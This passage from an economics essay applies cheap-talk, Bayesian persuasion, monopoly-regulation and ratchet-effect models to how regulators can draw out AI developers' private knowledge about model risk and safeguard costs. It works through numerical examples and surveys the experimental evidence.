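| Lower risk | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Higher risk | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
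| Highest risk | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

A developer at the first boundary wants a strictness of about 0.48, equally far from 0.27 and 0.70. Four ranges are impossible because the last would need a length of −0.05. As the bias grows, fewer ranges fit. Two ranges fit only if the bias is below 0.25, so at 0.25 or above the regulator learns nothing from the report.

Developers want their models to look safer than they are, so the vaguest report covers the safest models. A claim of lower risk is believable only if it leads to rules so lax that a developer whose model has a risk of, for example, 0.60 would not want them. The range of risks the claim covers must therefore extend low enough to put its midpoint at 0.27. Admitting to the highest risk is against the developer's interest, so the regulator can believe a fairly precise report of it.

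Even these three reports cut the regulator's average loss by about four-fifths, from about 0.083 with no report to 0.016. The developer's average loss always exceeds the regulator's by the square of the bias, 0.0025, so it falls by the same amount. Before learning its model's risk, the developer would prefer that the regulator could see the exact number, because the developer's average loss would then be 0.0025 instead of about 0.018.

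Crawford and Sobel show that equilibrium reports always take the form of such ranges, and that under further assumptions the regulator does better in the best equilibrium as the parties' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, so the theorem still holds.

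The theory does not guarantee that the parties will reach the most informative equilibrium. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey with the same title as the original paper, notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener responds to every message in the same way. A test proposed by Chen, Kartik and Sobel rejects an equilibrium if the sender with the least favorable information would rather reveal it. In this case, that sender is a developer whose model has a risk of 1 and who wants a strictness of 0.95. If the regulator ignored all reports, it would set 0.5, and with only two ranges it would set 0.8 for the riskier one. In both cases the developer would rather reveal its risk and face a strictness of 1. With three ranges it faces 0.93, which it prefers to 1, so only the three-range equilibrium passes.

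### A developer that can bind itself to a reporting rule

In the release example, cheap talk fails because the developer decides what to say after learning its model's type. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the sender commit in advance to a rule that determines what the receiver will learn. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report its full result. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though she understands what the prosecutor is doing.

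The developer's best rule in the release example is to call every low-risk model "safe", along with 7 in 12 of the high-risk ones. Out of 100 models, 70 low-risk and 17.5 high-risk ones are "safe", or 87.5 in all. The posterior for a "safe" model is 17.5/87.5 = 0.2, just low enough for free release. The remaining 12.5 are certainly high-risk and get safeguards. The payoffs are:

- Developer: 0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × 4 = 9.25
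- Public: 0.7 × 10 − 0.175 × 20 + 0.125 × 4 = 4

The developer does better than under full knowledge, which would give it 8.2, while the public gets exactly what it would get with no report. The public gains nothing because the developer has added high-risk models to the "safe" group until the regulator is only just willing to permit free release. A report can therefore follow its announced rule and change most of the regulator's decisions without benefiting the public.

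Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication can give the sender more than the best such rule does, so 9.25 is the most a developer can get from communication alone.

It therefore matters who designs the tests. The outside test from the first section, which half of the high-risk models passed, would leave the public with an average of 4.6. A developer designing its own test would make it slightly easier, so that 58% of high-risk models passed, and the public's gain of 0.6 would disappear. A law that required developers to publish every result but let them design the tests could therefore produce honest reports of little value to the public.

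Such a rule works only if the developer cannot break it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of real commitment include clinical trials, whose results major journals consider only if researchers registered the trial before enrolling patients. Without a similar commitment, a developer that the rule requires to call its high-risk model "unsafe" would earn 10 instead of 4 by calling it "safe", and a regulator that expected this would go back to imposing safeguards on everything. Reputation or evidence that nobody can forge may partly replace a binding rule.

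Frechette (2017) tested these predictions in a laboratory. When receivers could not verify the information, senders who could commit conveyed more of it than senders who could not, though less than the theory predicts. They also revealed more when the receiver was harder to convince.

### Different priors, hidden motives and the cost of lying

The developer's 9.25 depends on both sides sharing the same prior. If the developer designs its rule for a regulator with a prior of 0.3 but the regulator's prior is 0.35, the posterior after "safe" is about 0.24 instead of 0.2. The regulator then imposes safeguards on every model, so the developer gets 4. A cautious developer would therefore reveal more than the calculation requires, which would leave the public with some of the gain. Under cheap talk, a mistaken prior can hurt the public too. If 30% of models are high-risk but the regulator believes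 10% are, it permits free release of every model and the public averages 1.

The regulator may also not know the developer's motives. Suppose that some developers would never lie, perhaps because they expect to bear much of the damage, and that the regulator cannot tell which they are. If half of all developers are honest in this way, regardless of their models' risk, the others still report "low-risk" every time, but only 15 of every 85 models with that report are high-risk. The posterior is about 0.18, so the regulator permits free release. It does this only if at least 5 in 12 developers are honest. Below that share, it imposes safeguards on everyone, including honest developers with low-risk models.

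In experiments, uncertainty about motives has mostly been harmful. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private information about their own preferences reported to the same receiver. The senders exaggerated more and more as the experiment went on, until communication unravelled. Chung and Harbaugh found that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication but need not produce unbiased advice. Most of their subjects also showed a limited aversion to lying.

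*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies senders who bear a cost when they lie. In the release example, falsely reporting "low-risk" gains the developer at most 6, so a lying cost above 6 makes honest reporting an equilibrium, in which both sides average 8.2. A smaller cost helps the developer but not the public. If lying costs 3, there is an equilibrium in which developers of high-risk models lie 7 times in 12. A "low-risk" report then leaves the regulator indifferent between free release and safeguards, and it permits free release half the time. The developer of a low-risk model averages 7 instead of 4, but the public still averages 4 because free release after a "low-risk" report is, on average, no better for it than safeguards.

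### How people behave in experiments

All these equilibria assume that the regulator draws the right conclusions. At the prior of 0.3, a regulator that believed every report would leave the public with an average of only 1. Economists have run experiments since the 1990s to see how far people's behaviour departs from the theory.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a version of Crawford and Sobel's game on students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a known bias, so senders had a reason to exaggerate. No two students met more than once, which ruled out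 building a reputation.

The table gives the correlations that the most informative equilibrium predicts and those Cai and Wang observed. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no information got through.

| Sender's bias | Number and message: predicted | Observed | Number and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
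| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Communication got worse as the bias grew, which is what the theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, messages were more informative than the theory predicts, a result Cai and Wang call *overcommunication*. Receivers also trusted the messages too much. In theory, they should have ignored them at a bias of 4, but the correlation between message and action was 0.54.

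Receivers earned less because of this trust. At a bias of 4, they averaged 65.84 points but could have averaged 71.59 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.89, compared with 29.46 in equilibrium. In a 31-round session at this bias, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that the students learned from experience.

The receivers could have used the messages better. When the message was 5, the secret number averaged only 3.25. A receiver who answered that message with 3 would have averaged about 80 points, compared with about 70 for taking it at face value and choosing 5. A regulator might also do better by discounting developers' reports than by believing or ignoring them, but it would need to know how much developers typically exaggerate. The students saw the true number after every round, whereas a regulator may never learn how risky a model was.

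Other experiments had broadly similar results. According to Blume and colleagues, when Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz let sellers describe the quality of an asset, buyers often believed over-optimistic claims and paid too much, in a market where theory predicted no trade. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of such work. The experiments support the prediction that less information gets through as preferences diverge, but offer little or no support for the prediction that senders report in ranges. Senders tend instead to add some amount to the true number.

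Why people overcommunicate affects how far these results apply to AI companies. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two explanations: people may dislike lying, or they may not think through how the other side will respond. Cai and Wang favour limited reasoning, and could classify about 75% of their subjects by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in a simpler game. If limited reasoning is the main cause, a company with lawyers, policy staff and large sums at stake will probably reveal less than a student playing for some $10 to $30. More of the effect could carry over to companies if the main cause is dislike of lying, depending on how much influence the engineers who ran the tests have over the final report.

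## What private knowledge is worth in a single round of regulation

So far the regulator has only listened to the developer and then decided. It can also bargain, by offering something the developer wants in return for safeguards. The regulator learns more from the developer's answer to an offer than from a report alone, because the developer is bound by the terms it accepts. In this case, only the developer knows how much the safeguards cost, and a simple example shows how much that knowledge is worth.

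### The concession example

A package of safeguards is worth 10 to the public. It costs the developer either 2 (the cheap type) or 6 (the expensive type), and only the developer knows which. The regulator makes one offer of a concession, which could be money, a faster review or lighter duties elsewhere. The developer can accept and install the safeguards, or refuse and take its model to another jurisdiction, in which case both sides get 0. Assume for now that the public loses as much from a concession as the developer gains, and that a developer accepts when it is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

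A regulator that knew the developer's cost would offer exactly that amount. The public would get 8 from a cheap type and 4 from an expensive one, and the developer would get nothing beyond its costs. A regulator that doesn't know the cost has two sensible offers, 6 and 2. Both types accept 6, which gives the public 4. The cheap type's cost is only 2, so it keeps the other 4. This is its *information rent*, the extra payoff it earns only because the regulator doesn't know its type. An offer of 2 removes the rent but loses the expensive type, so the public gets 8 from a cheap type and 0 from an expensive one. An offer between 2 and 6 pays the cheap type more than it needs and still doesn't attract the expensive type.

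If a share p of developers are cheap types, the high offer gives the public 4 and the low offer gives it 8p. The low offer is better when more than half of developers are cheap types.

| Share of cheap types | Public's payoff, offer of 6 | Public's payoff, offer of 2 | Public's payoff if the regulator knew the cost | Public's loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 1.2, which developers receive as rent |
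| 50% | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 1.2, which nobody receives |

At 70%, the 1.2 is lost because three developers in ten leave without installing safeguards that were worth more than they cost. The low-cost types gain nothing from this. They earn a rent only if the regulator thinks high-cost types are common, so they benefit from any industry-wide claim that safety is costly, even if the claim isn't about their own costs.

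The two offers also differ in what the regulator learns. Both types accept an offer of 6, so their responses reveal nothing, which is called *pooling*. An offer of 2 is *separating* because only cheap types accept it, so the response reveals the developer's type. This information is useless to a regulator that will never deal with the developer again, but it matters a great deal over two rounds.

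Asking developers for their costs doesn't avoid the problem. If the regulator paid whatever cost they reported, every cheap type would report 6. The regulator could discourage false reports by accepting only a fraction x of the developers that report 6, which would cut the cheap type's gain from lying to 4x. The public would then average 8p + 4x(1 − 2p). That average is highest at x = 1 if p is below one half and at x = 0 if p is above it, so the regulator does best with one of the two simple offers.

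The regulator's best offer depends on the form of the concession. Cash has to come from taxes, which discourage work and investment. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, cite an estimate that each dollar raised costs taxpayers in developed countries about $1.30. A cash concession of 6 then costs the public 7.8, and the regulator should switch to the low offer once about 30% of developers are cheap types. A faster review might be worth 6 to the developer and cost the public only 3. If every concession cost the public half of what it was worth to the developer, the regulator should keep making the high offer until 78% of developers were cheap types.

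### The general result

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) solved this problem for a monopolist whose costs can lie anywhere in a range. The regulator sets prices and subsidies according to the costs the firm reports, so that the firm makes no loss and has no reason to misreport. The regulator maximises the consumers' gain plus α times the firm's profit, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Sappington explain that α may be below 1 because shareholders are richer than consumers or live in another jurisdiction. A state that regulates a company owned mostly elsewhere might therefore choose a low α.

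The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Let c be a developer's cost per unit of safeguards and s(c) the amount that the regulator requires of a developer reporting that cost. A developer with a cost of 3 could report 3.1, install the same amount as a developer whose cost really is 3.1, and end up better off than that developer by 0.1 for every unit. To keep it honest, the regulator has to leave it that much extra. Adding up these steps from c to the highest possible cost gives

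rent(c) = ∫ s(x) dx, from x = c to the highest cost.

A developer's rent therefore depends on how much the regulator requires of developers with *higher* costs than its own. The regulator can reduce rents by requiring less of expensive developers, but then it loses safeguards that were worth having. This is the trade-off between rent and efficiency. The best compromise is to treat each developer as if its cost were

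c + (1 − α) × F(c) / f(c),

and to require safeguards only as long as another unit is worth at least that much. F(c) is the share of developers with costs of c or less, and f(c) is the density of developers at c. Requiring more of developers at c raises the rent of everyone cheaper, so the adjustment is large when there are many cheaper developers and few at c itself. For the cheapest developer it is zero. That developer installs as much as it would if the regulator knew its cost, and also earns the largest rent. (The formula needs the adjusted cost to rise with c. If it doesn't, the regulator has to treat some neighbouring types alike.)

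Suppose the safeguards are a single package worth 10, costs are spread evenly between 2 and 10, and α is 0. Then F(c)/f(c) is c − 2, and the adjusted cost is 2c − 2, which is below 10 only when c is below 6. The regulator therefore offers 6, and half of developers accept. If the regulator knew each developer's cost, the gain would average 4 per developer and would all go to the public. Instead, the public gets an average of 2, developers get 1 in rent, and 1 is lost because developers with costs between 6 and 10 refuse. If α were 1, the regulator would offer 10, every developer would install the safeguards, and the whole gain of 4 would go to developers.

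The formula also requires a known distribution of costs, which nobody has for AI safeguards. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop this assumption and look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm is like. In the concession example, an offer of 6 gives the public 4 less than full knowledge would if the developer's costs are low, and an offer of 2 has the same shortfall if they are high. Choosing between the two offers by coin toss would reduce the shortfall to 2 on average in either case.

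Baron and Myerson's regulator can pay the firm, but many regulators cannot. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, and Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study regulators without this power. Amador and Bagwell find conditions under which a simple price cap is best. The best cap sometimes lets every type of firm stay in business and sometimes drives out those with the highest costs, so the regulator faces a choice similar to the one between an offer of 6 and an offer of 2.

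A firm doesn't always earn a rent from private knowledge. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) considers a firm that knows more than the regulator about its customers, rather than about its costs. If each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, the regulator can get the firm to use its knowledge entirely in the public interest. If each extra unit costs less, the regulator can't benefit from the firm's knowledge and sets one price regardless of demand. So a developer may gain much less from secrets about who will use its model than from secrets about its costs.

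### When the developer cannot walk away

All these rents depend on the developer's freedom to refuse. If the regulator can instead order the safeguards and enforce the order, the public gets 10 and pays nothing, while the developer bears a cost of 2 or 6. A regulator that knew the cost would give the same order, so the developer gains nothing from its private knowledge.

Between these extremes, leaving has some cost, such as lost customers. The table assumes that the regulator cannot charge the developer a fee.

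| What leaving costs the developer | Offer that keeps both types | Lowest offer that keeps the cheap type | Cheap type's rent at the higher offer | Lower offer is better if cheap types exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

A developer's outside option therefore matters as much as what it knows, and a regulator may be able to save more by making it costlier for the developer to leave than by learning about the developer's costs. Even in the last row, a regulator that could charge fees would face the old problem again, because it would want to set the low-cost type's fee 4 higher than the high-cost type's and wouldn't know which type a developer was.

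How much a company would lose by leaving depends on the law and on the model. To escape New York's RAISE Act, for example, a company would have to give up its customers in the state as well as move its head office. If only the company's own staff use a model, it has no customers to lose and could perhaps run the model from somewhere else. The threat to leave is therefore probably more credible for internal models than for products.

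The bargaining in these models is also artificial. Armstrong and Sappington say that economists assume the regulator makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer mainly for technical convenience. If the developer made the final offer, it could ask for nearly 10, whatever its costs were. A company may therefore win large concessions because of its bargaining power rather than anything it knows.

Cost information is still useful when the regulator can compel developers to install safeguards. If the safeguards were worth only 5, ordering a developer of the expensive type to install them would waste 1. A regulator that counted developers' costs would want to exempt the expensive type, and every developer would then claim to be that type.

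### Developers that are still learning

The firm in Baron and Myerson's model knows its own costs, but developers of a new technology may have only private opinions about its danger, and these can be wrong. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is at least as optimistic as the regulator about harm to third parties. In the first period, the developer can release its model to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can release or withdraw the model based on the results.

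Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm done to third parties. But if developers pay for damage after it happens, an optimistic one will expect a small bill and release its model too readily. Suppose a licence sells for 10, and the regulator expects it to cause 12 in harm while the developer expects 6. The developer therefore expects a profit of 4 from a sale that the regulator expects to produce a net loss of 2.

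The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. This can stop a harmful release, but it doesn't produce a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer sees more value in a trial, so it wants a larger one. To correct for this, the tax has to depend on what the developer believes. But more pessimistic developers would pay less, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

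The effect on trial size can be large. Suppose there are 100 million potential users, a trial with a million users always yields information, and one with 250,000 does so half the time. If the regulator expects the later gain per potential user to be 1% of the net harm per trial user, the model's formula gives an ideal trial of 250,000 users. A developer that expects 1.5% would choose 562,500.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule in two stages. If expected harm is low enough, the regulator permits full release at once. Otherwise, it caps the number of trial users and, after seeing the results, permits full release or orders withdrawal. The regulator makes both decisions using only its own beliefs, so it never has to ask for the developer's. In the model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome, which a tax at a fixed rate per licence generally cannot do. The rule also still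 works under limited liability, where a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means.

The paper suggests that restricted releases already happen voluntarily, citing Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. But a company that runs its own trial also chooses how large to make it.

The rule helps the regulator less in the release example. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial produces public information, and they say it is not meant to find out which type a developer is. In their model, beliefs differ because of honest disagreement. If only the developer sees the trial results, the regulator must again rely on a report it can't verify. The second stage also requires that the developer can withdraw the AI model, which is impossible once people have copied the weights. In that case, the regulator's best choice under their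 model is simply to permit or forbid release at the start. Where developers know much more than the regulator and the two mostly agree about risk, Guerreiro and colleagues favour making developers pay for actual damage, provided the law can make them pay.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes the regulator knows even less. In its model, the developer learns about the technology while building it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast. Development is irreversible, and the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, given the same beliefs.

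The danger is a developer that is only slightly optimistic. Suppose that with each further step the developer gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful, while the public gains 1 or loses 4. The developer will continue if it thinks the technology is more likely than not to be beneficial, but the public gains on average only if that probability is above 80%. If the developer privately puts the probability at 60%, it continues, and the public loses 1 per step on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1). The regulator can't distinguish this developer from one that is 95% sure. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst case is typically one where the only news that can arrive is bad, such as an accident. Each month without bad news then makes the developer just confident enough to continue, and without a limit the public's losses can grow indefinitely.

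The proposed solution is a fixed fee and a hard cap on development. Below the cap, the developer pays no extra tax for going further, so it stops whenever its private news is bad enough, and by then the regulator would want it to stop too. At the cap, it has to stop however optimistic it is. The fee equals what the developer could expect to gain by going up to the cap without learning anything, so the only rent it keeps is the value of what it learns privately. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the cap based only on its own evidence, not on the developer's assurances.

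This guarantee covers the worst case, but its drawback is that the cap sometimes halts a technology the developer knows is safe. The cap also requires a measure of how far development has gone, and Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computing power used in training. The state laws already set a threshold on this measure, but a developer that crosses it can continue development if it fulfils its duties.

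### What rival developers reveal

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition between firms can make the regulator's information problem worse, even though one firm might reveal what another conceals. In their model, the regulator decides whether to approve an innovation after hearing from the firms through cheap talk alone, with no payments or binding promises. The firm with the best product takes the whole market.

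If the established firm is the only innovator, it recommends approval when its product would improve, which is also when the public would benefit, so the regulator can follow its advice. If it has rivals, it recommends approval only when it would win the new market itself, and keeps quiet about improvements that would put it out of business. New entrants have nothing to lose, so they recommend any innovation that would let them win the market, even a harmful one, and the regulator cannot infer quality from their support.

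Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of beating the existing one, and the regulator fears harm enough to prohibit the innovation unless persuaded otherwise. If there is only one firm, the regulator approves half the time. With four firms, the best new product beats the existing one 94% of the time, but the established firm has the best product in only a quarter of those cases, so the regulator approves 23% of the time. Callander and Li see the same pattern in the 1930s, when the radio company RCA warned the American regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM stations and television. The regulator's restrictions delayed FM for well over a decade.

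This is a poor argument for an AI monopoly. The single firm is trustworthy in the model because its profit rises only when the public gains, whereas the developer in the release example profits from releasing a dangerous model. The result also depends on how firms lobby. With three or more firms, there is another equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth and the regulator ignores any single firm that deviates. Callander and Li set it aside because it requires firms to lobby when they have nothing to gain. They also exclude innovations that firms can test on a small scale or document with hard evidence. Still, their model gives a regulator reason to be careful when established developers warn against a new technology and newcomers praise it, since both might do so whatever the facts.

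### A choice of regulatory tracks

A regulator can also offer several sets of terms and let developers choose, so that their choices reveal how risky they are. Fryer proposes two tracks for AI companies. On the audited track, a company gives a certified auditor full access and gets lighter rules in return. On the liability track, nobody inspects the company, but it pays for any harm it causes. The audit is meant to attract safe companies and deter dangerous ones.

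Whether they do depends on the numbers. In the release example, a high-risk model on free release causes 120 of damage one time in four, for an expected damage of 30. If its developer had to pay in full, it would install safeguards and get 4. Suppose an audit costs the developer 1. A low-risk developer expects no accidents, so it would get 10 on the liability track but 9 on the audited track. Both types would choose liability. The outcome would still be good, but full liability would have achieved it without offering a choice of tracks.

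Suppose the developer can pay at most 20 of the damage. Its expected bill for a high-risk model falls to 5, so it releases the model freely and gets 5 instead of 4. Low-risk developers still prefer the liability track. Even after compensation, the public averages 2.5, less than the 4 it would get from requiring safeguards on every model. Compulsory insurance could help, because premiums would make the liability track expensive and insurers would cover damage that the developer could not. But Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Heavy liability can also deter useful products. Fryer himself describes companies that, because of the legal exposure, dropped hiring algorithms that were fairer than human judgment, although his evidence comes only from companies he works with.

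The choice works better if the second track requires safeguards instead of liability. A low-risk developer then gets 9 with the audit and 4 without it, so it chooses the audit. Suppose the audit fails half of high-risk models and no low-risk ones, and that failed models must have safeguards. A high-risk developer would average 6 on the audited track, so it would choose the audit too. A penalty of at least 4 for failing lowers that average to 4 or less, and the developer accepts safeguards from the start. The public then gets 8.2, as much as if the regulator knew every developer's type.

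Developers can sort themselves in this way only if they know how risky their models are. If every developer believed its model was low-risk, all would choose the audit. The public would average 4.6, as it did with the equally accurate outside test in the first section, and the penalty would fall on developers that had made an honest mistake.

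## Repeated rounds with a regulator that cannot bind its later decisions

A developer that accepts a low offer for its safeguards reveals that they cost it little. This does no harm in a single round, because the regulator makes no further offers. But most regulators deal with the same few companies year after year, and a regulator that has learned a developer's costs can set tougher terms next time. The developer then has a reason to hide that its costs are low. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, describe it in centrally planned economies, where planners revised incentive schemes in light of each firm's performance and firms underproduced to avoid demanding schemes later. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

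### What a binding rule would achieve

The ratchet effect depends on what the regulator can promise. *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator that can commit to a policy for the whole relationship. Laffont and Tirole explain why such a regulator should repeat the best one-round rule if the firm's type never changes. For a firm whose costs stay the same, a plan with different terms in each of two rounds is equivalent to a single round in which a lottery picks one of the two sets of terms. If such a plan beat the repeated rule, the lottery would beat the rule in a single round, so the rule would not be the best one-round rule.

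In the concession example, suppose 60% of developers are cheap types. The best one-round offer is then 2, which only cheap types accept, so the public gains 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average. Let d be the weight that both sides give to the second round relative to the first. Repeating the offer gives the public 4.8 + 4.8d, and no developer earns a rent. But the regulator must keep its promise to offer 2 again after a refusal, even though it then knows that the developer is an expensive type and that an offer of 6 would secure safeguards worth 10.

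If the developer's cost is drawn afresh each round, a regulator does better if it can commit to its later offers. The developer knows only its first cost when it signs the contract, so the regulator can promise every developer an offer of 6 in the second round and charge for it in advance. A developer expects to gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from that offer, so it will pay up to 2.4d now. Every developer then installs safeguards in the second round, and the public gets the whole gain of 6.4. The developer can earn rent only from what it knew at the start. With 30% cheap types, for example, the first offer would be 6 and a cheap type would keep 4 in the first round only.

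### Two rounds without a binding promise

Now suppose the regulator chooses its best offer in each round and cannot promise anything about the next. The developer's cost is the same in both rounds. It can refuse either offer, and a refusal leaves both sides with 0 for that round. Both sides know that 60% of developers are cheap types, and d is below 1.

If only cheap types accept the first offer, the regulator knows every developer's cost by the second round. It offers 2 to those that accepted and 6 to those that refused. A cheap type that refuses at first therefore earns 4 in the second round, which is worth 4d to it now. To accept in the first round, it needs 2 + 4d. The public then gets:

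- First round: 0.6 × (10 − 2 − 4d) = 4.8 − 2.4d
- Second round: d × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4) = 6.4d
- Total: 4.8 + 4d

The regulator could also put off learning anything by offering 6 to everyone in the first round and 2 in the second. That would give the public 4 + 4.8d.

| Weight of second round (d) | First offer needed to separate the types | Cheap type's rent | Public, types separated | Public, offers of 6 then 2 | Public, binding rule |
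|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 8.32 | 9.12 |

A regulator's inability to commit can increase the total gain while leaving the public worse off. Compared with the binding rule, the public loses 0.8d here, while developers with cheap safeguards gain 4d each, or 2.4d averaged over all developers. The total gain rises by 1.6d because developers with expensive safeguards install them in the second round instead of never.

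The result depends on what the regulator believes at the start. If only 30% of developers were cheap types, the best one-round offer would be 6. Everyone would accept it in both rounds, nobody would reveal their type, and a cheap type would earn 4 + 4d whether or not the regulator could commit. Fiocco and Strausz (2014), in *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects*, solve a general version of this game and show that a lack of commitment harms the public only when the regulator thinks cheap types are common. They trace the problem to the regulator's temptation to improve its offer to firms that have proved expensive, which leads cheap types to hold out.

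The premium shrinks if costs can change between rounds. Suppose that before the second round 20% of cheap types become expensive and 30% of expensive types become cheap, which keeps the share of cheap types at 60%. A cheap type that refuses the first offer now has only an 80% chance of still being cheap when the regulator offers 6, so a first offer of 2 + 3.2d is enough for it to accept. If more than half of expensive types became cheap, the regulator would offer 2 even after a refusal, and a cheap type would gain nothing by refusing.

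### "Take the money and run"

At d = 1, the first offer needed to separate the types reaches 6, which covers the expensive type's cost. By convention, an indifferent developer accepts, so the expensive type accepts too, and the regulator learns nothing about the developer's type from acceptance. Fiocco and Strausz let an indifferent firm refuse, so in their version separation is still possible at d = 1 but fails above it.

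The weight d can exceed 1 if the second round lasts longer or covers more customers. With d = 1.5, the cheap type needs a first offer of 8. An expensive type would accept it, install safeguards for 6, keep the remaining 2 and refuse the second-round offer of 2. Laffont and Tirole named this strategy "take the money and run". Any first payment large enough to make a cheap type reveal itself also attracts expensive types that plan to refuse the second offer, so the regulator does better by offering 6 first and 2 later.

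When cheap types are more common, the regulator can learn some developers' types from the first round. Suppose that 80 of 100 developers are cheap types, d is still 1.5, and the first offer is 2. In equilibrium, 60 cheap types accept. The other 20 refuse along with the 20 expensive types, so half of those that refused are cheap. At that share, the regulator is indifferent between offering 6 and offering 2. It offers 2 again, so the cheap types that refused gain nothing by refusing. The public gets 14.4, compared with 13.6 from offering 6 and then 2, and 16 under a binding rule. The public gets less than under the binding rule only because 20 cheap types went without safeguards in the first round.

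### When costs can take any value

With only two possible intrinsic costs, the regulator can at least sometimes separate the types. But Laffont and Tirole prove that if intrinsic costs can take any value in a range, no first-round payment scheme leads every type to reveal its cost.

In the model, the regulator sees only a firm's final cost, after the manager's savings. Suppose some scheme led every type of firm to a different final cost. The regulator could then work out each firm's intrinsic cost and leave it no profit in the second round.

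If a firm imitates one whose intrinsic cost is higher by 0.01, the regulator overestimates its cost by 0.01 in the second round, and the firm keeps the difference, worth 0.01d now. To deter this, the first-round scheme must make the firm lose at least 0.01d by imitating the less efficient firm. Imitating a slightly more efficient firm costs it nothing in the second round, because it can quit and would have made no profit in that round anyway. The first-round scheme must therefore not reward that imitation. But if a firm loses 0.01d in the first round by posing as slightly less efficient, it gains about 0.01d by posing as slightly more efficient, so no scheme can satisfy both conditions.

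Firms with different costs therefore have to behave alike. When they differ only slightly, either nearly all of them aim for the same final cost or the equilibrium is extremely complicated and still involves a lot of imitation. In a single round, the regulator would separate them all, under a mild condition on how costs are distributed. Laffont and Tirole find essentially the same with a large but finite number of types. If costs are nearly constant instead of fixed, the regulator can separate the types but does better when they all behave alike. They conclude that the regulator can give firms in this position only weak incentives, with pay that depends little on performance.

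Freixas and colleagues reached a different conclusion about incentives. Their firm has one of two possible productivities, and in the main case the planner pays it a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may choose early terms that would be wrong in a single round, usually with a higher bonus than in the best one-round scheme. A productive firm then loses more money by holding back. Whether the ratchet effect calls for stronger or weaker early rewards thus seems to depend on how finely firms differ.

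### What this implies for AI developers

These models describe factories and utilities, so applying them to AI is an inference. Suppose a developer finds that it can closely monitor its internal AI agents at little cost. If it tells the regulator, the regulator may require the same monitoring for every later AI model. The developer may therefore prefer to report that monitoring is slow and expensive, or to avoid finding out how cheap it could be.

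Admitting a risk could have a similar effect. In the release example, the regulator permits free release when the prior is 0.1. If the developer's risk level is permanent, a developer that admits to being high-risk at that prior loses 6 on this model and 6d on the next. A reward of 6 for admitting the risk would cover the first loss but not the second. The effect is probably stronger for costs than for risks, since costs are more likely to carry over to the next model.

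The ratchet may be weaker in AI than in a planned economy. California's law mostly leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, so officials have few technical standards to tighten after a revealing report. Stricter requirements would have to come through new legislation, perhaps prompted by the incident reports that Cal OES may pass to legislators. Laffont and Tirole also contrast their model with one by Bengt Holmström, in which an agent's pay in a competitive market depends on his past performance, so he tries to prove that he is efficient. A developer whose customers or investors reward cheap and effective safeguards would have a similar reason to show them off.

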